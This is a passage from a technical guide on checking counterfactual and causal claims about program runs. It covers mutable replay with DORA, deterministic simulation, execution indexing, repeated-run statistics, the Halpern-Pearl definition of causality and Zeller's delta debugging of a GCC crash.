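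The live part should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can affect. Otherwise, an altered run could charge a customer twice or overwrite the original run's output file. The sandbox also needs copies of files and databases as they were at the checkpoint. If it uses today's files, the altered run combines past program state with present data, so its result may not show what the original program would have done.

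Going live changes the run even if the tester doesn't alter a variable, because the clock now shows a later time. A program that checks whether a login has expired will reject it because the recording is a day old. The tester should therefore continue twice from the same checkpoint, once with the change and once without it. If the unchanged run also rejects the login, the rejection isn't evidence about the variable. Setting the sandbox's clock to the recorded time removes this particular difference.

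### Mutable replay

Going live discards the rest of the recording, although much of it may still apply. For example, a program with one extra `printf` makes one or two new system calls and then carries on as before. Mutable replay is designed to keep using the log in such cases. *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) describes the main example, DORA, a research system built on Scribe.

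They start from a recorded run e of a program P and a modified program P′. The modification can be to the code, the input or the environment. (A tester can express a state change this way too, by adding a line such as `x = 10;` at the right place.) P′ has many possible runs, since the outside world could respond to it in many ways. Viennot and colleagues want the run that differs least from the recording:

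d(e, e*) = min d(e, e′), taken over all possible runs e′ of P′,

where d is a cost function that measures the difference between two runs and e* is the run that the system should find. This is another version of the nearest-world idea, but here the distance is between sequences of events, most of them system calls.

No system can always find e*. P′ might begin with an infinite loop, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Even when the problem is solvable in principle, the number of possibilities is enormous. An extra network read could return any sequence of bytes, and signals could arrive between any two instructions.

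DORA therefore considers only two explanations when an event in the altered run doesn't match the log:

- The event is an addition. DORA performs it and keeps the log at the same place.
- The event matches one later in the log. DORA deletes the events in between, up to a limit of 10,000.

Each match lowers a run's score by 3, and each addition or deletion raises it by 1. DORA keeps a tree of partly completed runs and always continues the one with the lowest score. If that run diverges again, DORA adds new branches to the tree and continues from whichever run now has the lowest score. It stops at the first run that reaches the end.

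Viennot and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that prints the current time. They record it, then change it to write the time to a file. The two programs make different system calls, but the file should contain the time from the recording. The costs develop like this:

| Event in the altered run | What DORA does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 85 events as the program starts | Matches them | −255 |
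| Two requests for memory, and opening the file | Adds all three | −252 |
| Reading the clock | Matches it | −255 |
| Checking the new file's properties | Adds it | −254 |
| Reserving memory for output | Deletes the old check, then matches | −256 |
| Writing to the file | Adds it | −255 |
| Exiting | Deletes the old write, then matches | −257 |

In the third row, the altered program receives the original time. In the fifth row, DORA could also have treated the memory request as an addition, at a cost of −253, but it chose the option with the lower cost of −256.

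The program containing `f` would probably work the same way. If `f(20)` were changed to `f(10)`, the clock reading would still match, so the seed would be the same and r would be 6. The altered run would print −4 instead of 120, which DORA would treat as one added write and one deleted write.

The search is fast because a long series of matches gives a run such a good score that DORA rarely goes back to an earlier choice. It may therefore miss a better run. Viennot and colleagues accept this because recordings can contain billions of events, and guaranteeing the best result would take far too long.

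### How well DORA worked

DORA's developers tested it with 32 changes to nine widely used programs, including the web server Apache and the database MySQL. Some changes added logging, some fixed known security bugs and others were complete upgrades. Recording slowed the programs by 2.2 to 9.7%. They report that DORA found the closest run for every change in their main tests, although in general it can't prove that a run is the closest.

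One substantial change, turning on detailed logging in the web server Nginx, added 508 system calls and deleted 1,064. In another test, a recording of version 2.4.1 of the database Redis replayed successfully with each of the next 12 releases. Making Apache log more details of each request also revealed a previously unreported bug, because the altered run produced incomplete log entries.

A log sometimes ends before the altered program finishes. In the Squid test, a malicious request crashed the original program but not the patched version. DORA then switched the patched version to live execution, and it handled new requests. This is direct evidence for a claim such as "if the patch had been installed, that request would not have crashed the server".

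DORA couldn't replay a recording of Apache 2.2.18 on the next version because changes to a core library had rearranged the memory that threads share. It also can't handle a change from ten threads to five, since the recording doesn't specify which of the five should do each original thread's work.

Viennot and colleagues give a harder example involving MySQL. An attacker adds an entry to a database that numbers entries in the order they are added. A patch that blocks the attack also changes the numbers of all later entries. DORA then fails to find the closest run because the new numbers don't match the log, even though the patched program behaves correctly.

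The example points to a weakness in using overall similarity. DORA favours runs whose events after the change match the recording, although a real change may have large consequences. Fine raised the same problem against Lewis. DORA is less exposed to it than a general comparison of worlds, because the modified code still determines what the program does with each result. But when an addition and a deletion are both plausible, the cost function favours whichever keeps the rest of the run closer to the recording. This can bias the test towards "true" when the claim is that an effect would have been small.

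DORA is a prototype for Linux 2.6.35, a kernel from 2010, so few testers will be able to use it as is. A tester can still follow its method manually by listing the system calls in both runs, keeping the recorded result wherever the calls correspond, and writing down an assumption for each new call.

### Putting the outside world inside the boundary

Another approach is to replay the whole computer instead of a single program. The emulator QEMU can record an entire virtual computer. QEMU's *Record/replay* lists external input, hardware clocks and interrupts among the events that it logs. Because the operating system and disk are part of the replayed computer, an altered program could read a file on that disk that the original run never opened. The recorded interrupts still come from the original run, however, so a tester would need to continue live from a saved state.

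Deterministic simulation extends this approach to several machines. FoundationDB's developers test their distributed database by running a whole cluster inside one process, with a simulated network and simulated disks. A single seed determines all the random events. If the tester changes a message, the simulated machines respond to the new message, whereas a recording contains only the old replies. But a claim that is true in the simulation may be false in practice if, for example, the real network loses messages in ways that the simulated one doesn't.

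Keeping the seed fixed doesn't always keep the random events fixed. Suppose the example program called `f(20)` and then `f(30)`, drawing 6 and 3, so that it printed 120 and 33. Someone says, "if the first call had been skipped, the second would still have printed 33". With the same seed and no first call, the second call gets the 6 and prints 180. If "held fixed" means the seed, the claim is false, because the program really would have printed 180.

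But r might stand for something outside the program, such as how many items the second customer ordered. Skipping the first customer wouldn't change that, so the tester should give the second call its original 3, and the claim is true. A simulation can support this reading by using a separate random number generator for each customer or machine. If they share one, an extra draw early in the altered run can change every later random event, and the tester may mistake those differences for effects of the change being tested.

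### Multiverse debugging

An ordinary debugger follows one run at a time, but a multiverse debugger lets the programmer explore a tree of possible runs that branches wherever a nondeterministic event could have gone differently. For `f(10)`, the tree would have seven branches, one for each r, with results from −8 to −2. The tree doesn't replace the recording, because to check a claim about the run that printed 120, the tester still has to pick the branch where r is 6.

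The tree is most useful when the recording contains no value for an event. If the altered run makes a new request to a server, the tester can explore separate branches in which the server replies, returns an error or never responds. If the claim is true in all three branches and there are no other relevant possibilities, the missing reply doesn't matter.

Input and output can make such trees unreliable. Suppose a program turns a motor and then reads a sensor to find the motor's position. If the programmer goes back to a state before the turn but the motor stays where it is, the next reading will combine the old program state with the new motor position, which no ordinary run could do. MIO, a 2025 multiverse debugger for microcontrollers, restricts input and output so that it shows only states an ordinary run can reach. Its developers proved this property for a formal model of the debugger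 and demonstrated the system on a colour dial with a Lego motor and sensor.

The company Antithesis also uses the term, for larger systems. It runs software in a deterministic virtual machine, where a user can go back to an earlier moment, run commands and continue along a new branch. Because the virtual machine controls the sources of randomness, the user can also repeat the new branch exactly. By contrast, an altered run that goes live on an ordinary computer is hard to reproduce unless someone records it too.

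### Replaying requests to a database

Web applications often keep most of their lasting state in a database, which makes a different recording boundary possible. R3, a research tool from 2023, records users' requests and information about the order of their database transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that take effect together. Developers can then run modified code on past requests, a technique called retroaction. This suits claims such as "if the signup page had checked for duplicates, the second account would not exist".

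To test the claim that a duplicate check would have prevented the second account, the tester restores the database to its state before the first signup and sends both requests through the modified code, with their transactions in the recorded order. The order can matter if the two requests overlapped, because both may check for duplicates before either adds an account, and both accounts are then created despite the new check. Running the requests one after the other would miss this.

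Recording at this level adds much less overhead than logging every memory access, and the modified code can differ considerably from the original. However, the method covers only what passes through the database and the recorded requests. If the application keeps a list of recent signups in ordinary memory, or sends emails through another company's service, the tester must handle those separately.

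### What remains unfixed

The network is usually the largest gap. If an altered program reads from a connection in the recording, DORA gives it the data that originally arrived there, then signals the end of the data when that runs out. This is reasonable if the program now reads the same reply in smaller pieces. But if the altered program requests the price of a different product from a shop's server, the recorded reply still contains the price of the original product. A test server can give a better reply if it has the same data the real server had at the time.

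Recording one program doesn't capture the memory of the server it was talking to, so the tester often can't tell how that server would have responded. Recording both machines helps only if the order of the messages between them is also preserved. Testers can rarely record services that belong to other companies, so they have to state an assumption, such as "the payment service would have accepted the card".

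Timing remains a problem even on one machine. Suppose a recording switches from thread A to thread B when A has completed 1,000 branches. If the change makes A skip a loop, its thousandth branch may be in another function, and a switch there wouldn't correspond to the original one. The replay could instead switch at the same line of code, but A may never reach that line. DORA makes such events less sensitive to small changes by moving them to points where a thread enters the kernel, such as system calls. In tests of Scribe, this delayed the affected signals by less than 100 microseconds on average. After a larger change, several orderings of events can be equally faithful to the recording.

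The altered run also takes a different amount of time, which matters if the program has a deadline. Skipping a slow calculation might allow a request to finish before a five-second limit, while adding debug messages might push it past the limit. If a replay supplies the recorded clock readings, the program can't detect either effect. To find out whether the request would have met its deadline, a tester has to let the program read the real clock, but then the processor's speed and other programs on the machine will also affect the answer.

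## Reading the result and how far it generalises

When an altered run ends, the tester has to decide what it shows about the claim. Seven verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The antecedent held at the stated moment, and the observable matches the consequent | Yes |
| Refuted | The antecedent held at the stated moment, and the observable contradicts the consequent | Yes |
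| Antecedent never held | The value at the stated moment was something else | No |
| State not reachable | The claim is about real calls, and no permitted input produces the altered state | No |
| Crashed for an unrelated reason | The run stopped before it decided the consequent, and the antecedent didn't cause the crash | No |
| Did not finish in time | A time limit ended the run before it decided the consequent | No |
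| Varies between runs | Repeats of the same altered run disagree about the consequent | No |

The last five are all forms of "unresolved". The tester should report which one occurred, because the remedies differ. If the antecedent never held, the tester needs another input, but a run that timed out may only need a longer time limit.

Crashes are the hardest results to classify. When the tester sets n to zero just before the loop in `average([4, 6, 8])`, the function divides zero by zero. The claim "the loop would be skipped" is still "confirmed", because the run passed the loop without entering it before crashing. The crash refutes the claim "the function would return 0", at least if the claim is read as changing only n, because the code divides by n after the loop. A crash can also be unrelated to the claim, as when Python runs out of memory while the tester builds a list of ten billion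 numbers, before `average` starts.

In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) set 436 variables in a run of the GNU C compiler to their values from another run. The compiler stopped with an error message about inconsistent state. He counted this outcome as unresolved because it wasn't the crash he was investigating.

A run that is cut off before the program finishes can still settle some claims. Reaching the 1,001st pass confirms "the loop would run more than a thousand times", and a run that is still going after one second refutes "it would finish within a second". But reaching a time limit, however long, cannot confirm "it would never finish".

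Treating an unresolved test as a refutation leads to contradictions. In the version of `average` that drops missing values, the list [4, 6, 8, None] leaves n at 3. If that run refuted "if n were 4, the average would be higher", it would also refute "if n were 4, the average would not be higher". But for any particular list of four numbers, one of those claims is true.

According to CrossHair's *The Details*, the command `crosshair check` exits with code 0 if it found no counterexample, 1 if it found one, and 2 for any other error. A script that treats every code except 0 as a refutation would count an error such as a misspelled file name as evidence against the claim. Code 0 doesn't confirm the claim, since the search may have missed a counterexample.

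### The control run

A debugger, tracing script or recorder can change what a program does. A control run checks for this by using the same tools and stops as the altered run but making no change, as in the earlier check that assigned n the value it already had. If its result differs from that of a plain run without the tools, the tools are interfering, and the tester should fix that before drawing any conclusion.

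Timing is a common source of interference. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, describe a test that sleeps for one second and then checks that a timer is within 10 milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine but failed six of 100 under load. A slow debugger could have the same effect, and without a control run the tester would blame the change for the failure.

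The number of programs running at once can also affect the results. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the tests of the quantum-computing library Qiskit 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. Qiskit's developers told the researchers that the study's first set-up ran more tests in parallel than usual. When the researchers ran fewer in parallel, the results varied less.

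Some programs behave differently under any instrumentation. For these, Sumner and Zhang's *Identifying Execution Points for Dynamic Analyses* describes a tool that works from core dumps, the memory snapshots a program can leave when it crashes. The tool adds nothing to the program, but the snapshot covers only the moment of the crash.

### Comparing runs that take different paths

An altered run often takes a different path from the original, so step 12 of one run may not correspond to step 12 of the other. Line numbers alone aren't enough to match steps inside loops, where the same line can run many times.

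Sumner and Zhang use a program much like this one to show what can go wrong:

```python
for i in range(3):
    x = int(input())
    if x % 2:
        show(x)
```

Suppose a program reads three numbers in a loop and calls `show` on each odd one. The inputs are 2, 4 and 5 in the original run, and 1, 4 and 5 in the altered run. Matching the first call to `show` in each run would pair the 5 from the third pass through the loop with the 1 from the first.

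Some replay tools identify a moment by its line and a counter that goes up by one at each function call and each return to the top of a loop. This works within one run, but the extra call in the altered run throws the counter off:

| Pass | Original x | Original counter at the `if` | Altered x | Altered counter at the `if` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

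Comparing the two runs pass by pass shows that x differs only in the first pass. A tester who compared them at counter 2 instead would think that x had changed from 5 to 4.

Execution indexing does this kind of matching automatically. Xin, Sumner and Zhang, in *Efficient Program Execution Indexing*, label each moment of a run with the loops, branches and calls that contain it. Their example program has a loop at line 2, which calls a function at line 3. After the loop, line 5 calls the same function again. The function reads from a file at line 9. The original run goes through the loop twice, so it reads three times, and the reads have these labels:

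- [2, 3, 9], in the first pass
- [2, 2, 3, 9], in the second pass
- [5, 9], after the loop

If the tester forces the loop to end before its first pass, the altered run reads only once, after the loop. A replay tool that counted executions would supply the data from the first read in the recording, because this is the first time line 9 runs. The label [5, 9] correctly matches this read with the third one in the recording. Call stacks, the lists of functions in progress, aren't enough to tell every read apart, because the first two recorded reads have the same stack.

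The program produces these labels by keeping a list as it runs. It adds an entry when it reaches a branch or a call, and removes the entry when the branch's paths rejoin or the call returns. This slowed ten benchmark programs by 42% on average.

The original method sometimes gives the same point two labels. In `if a or b: action()`, the program checks `b` only if `a` is false, so it can reach `action()` in two ways, and each has its own label. Sumner and Zhang's later version labels a point using only the chain of calls, the number of passes through each active loop and the current instruction, so `action()` gets the same label either way. This version slowed programs by 25% on average. A tester working by hand can use the same three details, as in "line 5, on the third pass through the loop, in the call from line 10".

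Matching by pass can still be wrong. If the altered run of `average` gets [4, 8] instead of [4, 6, 8], its second pass adds 8, while the original's second pass adds 6. Depending on what the tester wants to know, the 8 may correspond to the 6 in the same position or to the 8 in the original's third pass. Xin and colleagues give a similar example with the inputs "acb" and "ab", and let the programmer mark the line that reads each letter so that the runs match by letter. They point out that no algorithm can always find the right correspondence, because it depends on what the programmer has in mind. Even with such marks, their method fails on some automatically generated parsers, whose loops and branches reflect little of the input's structure.

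Memory addresses need matching as well. Sumner and Zhang warn in *Memory Indexing* that differences between runs don't reflect differences in meaning unless the runs are aligned first. For example, the same object may have a different address in each run although nothing important has changed.

### Choosing what to compare

The tester can often avoid most of this matching by choosing a narrow observable. To check the claim "the loop would be skipped", the tester only needs to record whether the loop body ran. A full comparison of the two traces would also list every later difference.

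Programmers compare whole traces, usually of a successful and a failed run, to locate bugs. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (2026) calls this trace diffing. It is useful for finding hypotheses but poorly suited to checking a specific claim. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that a difference between two traces may reflect only natural variation. If two control runs differ in the same way, the difference isn't evidence about the change.

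An observable can also leave out too much. The set of executed lines, which Hasanov and colleagues use, shows whether a run reached a branch. But it is the same whether a loop runs three times or four, so it can't test the claim "if the list had four numbers, the loop would run four times". Testing that claim requires counting the passes through the loop.

### Programs that vary between runs

Suppose nobody recorded the C program from the previous section or noted its output. When x is 10, the program can print any whole number from −8 to −2, depending on the hidden number r.

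An altered run that prints −4 therefore shows only that the original program *might* have printed −4 with x at 10. Showing that it *would* have requires the same result for every value that r could have had. Other runs print −7 or −2, so the verdict on "it would have printed −4" is "varies between runs". But "it would have printed a negative number" is confirmed without a recording, because it is true for all seven values.

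Most programs have too many hidden conditions to list, so the tester repeats the altered run instead. Let p be the exception rate, meaning the share of altered runs in which the consequent fails. The probability that n independent runs contain no exception is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the exception rate p is 5%, the probability that 59 runs all agree is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. This is below 5%, so after 59 agreeing runs we can conclude at 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. With 58 runs, the probability is about 0.051, which is slightly too high. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were 5% or higher, a streak this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

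For other rates, Kim and colleagues give the formula

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p),

where q is the desired probability of seeing at least one exception. With q at 95%, it gives:

| Exception rate to rule out | Agreeing runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The lower rates matter in practice. Kim and colleagues found 62 Qiskit tests that both passed and failed on the same code. Half of them failed in fewer than about one run in 1,100, and 59 runs would have about a 5% chance of catching a failure that rare. But randomness inside a program doesn't always affect the observable. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) covers 123 tests of probabilistic programs. Most of the tests could vary in theory, but only six did when the researchers ran each one 200 times.

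The formula assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to break. The C program uses the time in whole seconds as its seed, so a script that starts it 59 times within a second tests only one or two seeds. Kim and colleagues also warn that shared machine conditions can cluster failures, which produces longer streaks of runs without a failure.

More runs don't help if the test set-up never triggers the exception. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that other researchers had seen both pass and fail, and ran each one 100 times normally and 100 times under heavy load. Only 62 gave varying results on their machine, while 61 passed every completed run. One test that made two web requests failed 51 times under load but never without it. Across all 137 tests, load made little difference: runs under load exposed variation in 51 tests, and ordinary runs in 49. Load is worth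 adding when the claim depends on timing, but it can't change how often a random draw makes a test fail.

Repeated control runs are just as important. Suppose a program crashes about once in 1,000 runs, and someone claims that a small edit would have prevented one of those crashes. If the edited program runs 59 times without crashing, that is very weak evidence, because the unedited program has about a 94% chance of doing the same. 2,995 clean runs would be much stronger evidence that the edit lowers the crash rate, but they would not settle whether it would have prevented that particular crash.

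### From one run to every run

The call `average([])` agrees with the general claim "whenever n is zero the function returns 0" but can't establish it, and a call with an unusual object refutes it:

```python
class Odd:
    def __len__(self):
        return 0
    def __bool__(self):
        return True

average(Odd())
```

Python uses `__len__` to find the object's length and `__bool__` to decide whether it counts as true. So n is 0, but `not xs` is false, and the function divides zero by zero. The claim still holds for ordinary lists, because Python treats a list as false exactly when its length is zero.

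For claims that nobody can settle so easily by reading the code, the stronger tests are property-based testing, bounded checking and proof. In property-based testing, the tester writes down a general claim and a tool such as Hypothesis tries many generated inputs. This test checks that the average never exceeds the largest number in the list:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

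@given(st.lists(st.floats(0, 100), min_size=1))
def test_average(xs):
    assert average(xs) <= max(xs)
```

The claim is false for [0.1, 0.1, 0.1], because rounding errors make the function return 0.10000000000000002. Lists of widely spread numbers never come close to breaking the claim, so a thousand such lists would be weak evidence for it. The arithmetic for repeated runs applies here too, but it limits only how often exceptions occur among the inputs that the tool generates, and users may supply quite different ones. For a claim about what happens "whenever n is zero", generating thousands of ordinary lists would be almost useless, because only the empty list satisfies the antecedent. The tester would have to vary the type of `xs` instead.

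Bounded checking tries every input up to some limit. For example, there are 781 lists of up to four items drawn from a set of five numbers. If a claim holds for all of them, no exception exists within those limits, but a list of five items might still break it.

Checking inputs up to a limit proves a claim if the tester can also show that no input beyond the limit could violate it. An example is the claim "whenever the cost is below 27, the parcel goes by bike" about the delivery function `quote`. A parcel with a weight of 14 or more, or a distance of 27 or more, always costs at least 27. The tester therefore needs to check only weights from 0 to 13 and distances from 0 to 26, which is 378 inputs. All those that cost less than 27 go by bike, so the claim is true for every permitted input.

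A solver can prove the same claim without trying any inputs. It takes the formulas that symbolic execution produces for `quote` and searches for a van delivery that costs less than 27. The cheapest costs exactly 27, so the solver finds none. When CrossHair has examined every path this way, it can report "Confirmed over all paths".

Such a proof depends on how well the formulas describe the program. In exact arithmetic, the average of a list can never exceed its largest number, so a solver that treated Python's floating-point numbers as real numbers could "prove" that claim, even though [0.1, 0.1, 0.1] refutes it in Python. CrossHair makes this approximation, so it never reports a confirmed result when its formulas contain floating-point numbers.

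CrossHair also assumes that the code is deterministic, always finishes and runs in a single thread. It considers only subclasses (specialised versions of a type such as `list`) that Python has already loaded. A subclass of `list` that isn't yet loaded could define `__bool__` as `Odd` does, and an empty list of that type would crash `average` in the same way. An ordinary empty list can also cause the crash if another thread adds an item after line 2 sets n to zero but before line 6 checks the list. We can therefore claim only that `average` returns 0 when n is zero and `xs` is an ordinary list that nothing else changes during the call.

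## Testing whether one thing happened because of another

The earlier claim was that `average([])`, without its check for an empty list, failed because n was zero. A tester can check this by stopping the call just before the division, setting n to 1 and letting it continue. The function then returns 0.0 instead of failing, so the call would not have failed but for n being zero. Lawyers use this same "but-for" test, as Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

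The tester has to describe the effect as carefully as the cause. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses April rain that delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain didn't cause the fire, because the forest would have burned anyway, but it did cause the fire to happen in June. Similarly, a slow network may explain why a program crashed at 10:05 without explaining why it crashed at all.

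### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a and b are both true when a program reaches these lines:

```python
if a or b:
    fail()
```

If the tester sets only a or only b to false, the program still fails because of the other. By the but-for test, neither condition caused the failure, even though nothing else could have caused it.

A backup causes a similar problem. In this sketch, a program tries to write to a file that its main code has closed too early. A timer also closes the file, but only if it is still open:

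```python
def save(main_closes, timer_on):
    closed_by_main = main_closes
    closed_by_timer = timer_on and not closed_by_main
    if closed_by_main or closed_by_timer:
        raise ValueError("file already closed")
```

In the call `save(True, True)`, the main code closes the file and the timer does nothing. If the tester sets `main_closes` to false, the timer closes the file instead and the same error appears. The but-for test therefore wrongly rejects the claim that the call failed because the main code closed the file. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

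### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to hold some other things fixed while removing the supposed cause. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, "X was x" is a cause of an effect in a particular run if three conditions hold:

1. X really was x in that run, and the effect occurred.
2. The effect disappears when X gets some other value, possibly while the tester holds certain other variables at the values they had in that run.
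3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

In symbols, the second condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where x′ is the new value, W is the set of variables held fixed, w is their original values and ¬φ means that the effect φ doesn't occur. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

In the file example, the variable to hold is `closed_by_timer`, which was false in the original run. The tester sets `main_closes` to false, waits until the program has computed `closed_by_timer`, and resets it to false. The error does not occur, so the main code closing the file was a cause. The timer was not a cause, because switching it off makes no difference, whatever else the tester holds at its original value.

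When `a` and `b` are both true in `if a or b`, holding other variables fixed doesn't show that either one alone is a cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) makes this point about a forest that either lightning or a dropped match would have set on fire. The cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". He adds that what people usually call a cause is often only part of one. A tester could therefore report that the program failed because `a` and `b` were both true, and that either alone would have been enough.

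Python complicates this example because it doesn't evaluate b when a is true, which makes b more like the timer. The tester can represent this by adding a variable for "b triggered the failure", which is true only if a is false and b is true. If the tester holds that variable at false and changes a, the failure doesn't happen, so a alone becomes the cause. Halpern gets the same result when he adds such a variable to the forest fire example, and he considers this reasonable because adding the variable shows that we care how the fire started. A tester should find out whether the speaker cares which condition triggered the failure.

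The rule that W must keep its original values also matters. For example, `if (a and b) or c: fail()` fails because of c when a and c are true and b is false. If the tester could set b to true and c to false, the program would fail only if a were true, although a played no part in the real run. The 2001 definition counted a as a cause in such cases, which prompted the first revision.

The definition therefore requires at least one extra intervention whenever a backup exists, and the tester has to find which variables to hold fixed. With 20 candidates, there are more than a million possible sets. Halpern proves that checking a single supposed cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A good place to start is with the variables whose values changed in the altered run. In the file example, only `closed_by_main` and `closed_by_timer` changed.

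Holding the timer fixed departs from the earlier advice to change only what the antecedent mentions because it tests a different claim. "The write failed because the main code closed the file" is true. But "If the main code had not closed the file, the write would have succeeded" is false, because the timer would have closed it. A tester who held the timer fixed should say so, or readers may take the result as support for the false claim.

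The definition also has counterexamples. Suppose a program's test mode deliberately introduces an error and then handles it, so the run succeeds. If the tester holds the error in place and turns test mode off, the run fails. By the definition, the run succeeded because test mode was on, but without test mode there would have been no error to handle. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. He proposes ignoring altered situations that are much less normal than the real one. For code, reading "normal" as "reachable" would also rule out the test in the file example, since no input leaves the timer on and the file open, so the tester has to use judgment.

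### Delta debugging

So far, the tester has had a suspect. Delta debugging is an automatic way to find one. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes how it starts from a passing run and a failing run, breaks the difference between them into small changes, and tries combinations of those changes. Each trial has one of three outcomes:

- **Fail:** the original failure occurs.
- **Pass:** the program works normally.
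- **Unresolved:** something else happens, such as a different error.

Suppose this script crashes at its last command, because the one before it closed the log:

```
1  open log
2  print date
3  print user
4  print path
5  print size
6  print mode
7  close log
8  write log
```

The passing run is an empty script, and each small change adds one command. If a script writes to the log or closes it without opening it first, it stops with an "unknown file" error, and the run counts as unresolved.

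The simplest version of the algorithm, ddmin, shrinks the failing input. It splits the script into two parts and tests each part alone. If one fails, ddmin continues with that part. Otherwise, it leaves out one part at a time and continues with the rest if it still fails. If neither works, it splits the script into twice as many parts and tries again. It stops when the parts are single commands and removing any one of them prevents the failure.

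| Commands tested | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Pass | |
| 5–8 | Unresolved | Split into four parts |
| 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, each alone | Pass | |
| 7–8 | Unresolved | Leave out one part at a time |
| 3–8 | Unresolved | |
| 1–2 and 5–8 together | Fail | Drop 3 and 4 |
| 1–2 and 7–8 together | Fail | Drop 5 and 6, then try single commands |
| 1 and 2, each alone | Pass | |
| 7 and 8, each alone | Unresolved | Leave out one command at a time |
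| 2, 7 and 8 together | Unresolved | |
| 1, 7 and 8 together | Fail | Drop 2 |
| 1 and 8 together | Pass | |
| 1 and 7 together | Pass | Stop |

After 17 tests, only the commands that open, close and write to the log remain. (The algorithm remembers earlier results, so it doesn't test any combination twice.)

Zeller calls such a result 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single change makes the failure disappear. The failure might remain if two changes are removed at once, as with a pair of brackets that are valid only together. Guaranteeing the smallest failing input could require testing every subset, but ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests for n changes, and at most about 2 log₂ n when a single change is responsible and every input containing it fails. For eight commands, those limits are 88 and 6. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) tries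 to reduce the number of tests by estimating how well the input fits the common assumption that adding to a failing input doesn't make it pass.

In one of Zeller's case studies, the Mozilla browser crashed while printing a web page. The algorithm reduced 95 recorded user actions to three in 82 test runs. It then took another 57 runs to reduce the page's 896 lines of HTML to one.

The test has to check for the original failure, or the search may end at a different one. When Zeller accepted any crash of the program flex, the algorithm ended with 2,121 characters of input that caused a different crash from the original. When he also required the same backtrace (the position in the code and the list of functions in progress), it ended with 6,749 characters.

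A more general version of delta debugging, called dd, shrinks the failing input and enlarges the passing input until they differ as little as possible. On the script above, it takes six tests to reach a failing script of commands 1–4, 7 and 8, and a passing script with the same commands except 7. It therefore reports command 7, which closes the log, as the cause.

### The GCC experiment

In 2002, Zeller used dd to explain a crash in version 2.95.2 of the GNU C compiler, GCC. The compiler crashed on a short C function containing the expression `z[0] + 1.0`. Starting from an empty file and treating each C token (a name, number or symbol) as a separate change, dd isolated "+1.0" after 21 tests, in about two seconds. Removing only the "+" or only the "1.0" caused a syntax error, which dd counted as unresolved.

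A C programmer can use this to avoid the crash, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside the compiler. Zeller therefore applied the same algorithm to the compiler's state. He ran GCC on the file with "+1.0" and on a copy without it, stopped both runs at the same place, and looked for the variables that differed. In each test, he copied some values from the failing run into the passing run and let that run continue.

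Copying pointers caused trouble because a pointer holds the memory address of other data. Zeller gives an example with four variables that differ between the runs, two of which are numbers that can be copied safely. The third, `first_loop_store_insn`, held the address 0x81fc4e4 in the failing run and 0x81fc4a0 in the passing run. Copying the failing run's address into the passing run makes the compiler crash at once, because the passing run has different data at that address, or none. This new crash is not evidence of what caused the original one.

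Zeller solved this with memory graphs. Each value in memory is a node, and each edge shows how the program gets from one value to another, for example by following a pointer or reading a field of a record. A tool called HOWCOME builds the graph from the program's variables and follows every data structure it finds. It then matches the graphs from the two runs and turns the unmatched parts into changes that it can apply separately.

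For example, if a list contains 14, 18, 20 and 22 in the passing run and 14, 15, 18 and 22 in the failing run, the changes are "insert 15" and "delete 20". To insert 15, HOWCOME creates a new element in the passing run's memory and links it to its neighbours there, so it never copies an address from the failing run.

HOWCOME compared the runs at three moments:

| Moment | Differing elements | Tests | Isolated difference |
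|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the compiler's main program | 1 | 0 | Name of the source file |
| During optimization | 871 | 44 | An extra "plus" node in the tree that represents the code |
| Shortly before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that makes the tree loop back on itself |

The loop explains the crash because a function that walks through the tree never reaches the end and keeps calling itself until the compiler runs out of stack memory. Together, the three results form what Zeller calls a cause-effect chain, from the file name through the plus node to the loop.

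### What the isolated cause does and doesn't show

Delta debugging needs a passing run that is similar enough to the failing run to compare. It can isolate a variable only if the variable exists in both runs with different values. It also reports just one of several possible causes. In the script above, removing the command that opens the log would have prevented the crash just as well as removing the command that closes it.

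With `if a or b`, the result can be more misleading. Suppose both conditions are false in the passing run and true in the failing run. The algorithm sets `a` to true in the passing run, the run fails, and the algorithm reports `a` as the cause. But setting `a` to false in the original failing run wouldn't prevent the failure, because `b` is still true. In the file example, the algorithm might report the timer if it tries that change first. To check for this, the tester should also reverse the isolated difference in the original failing run.

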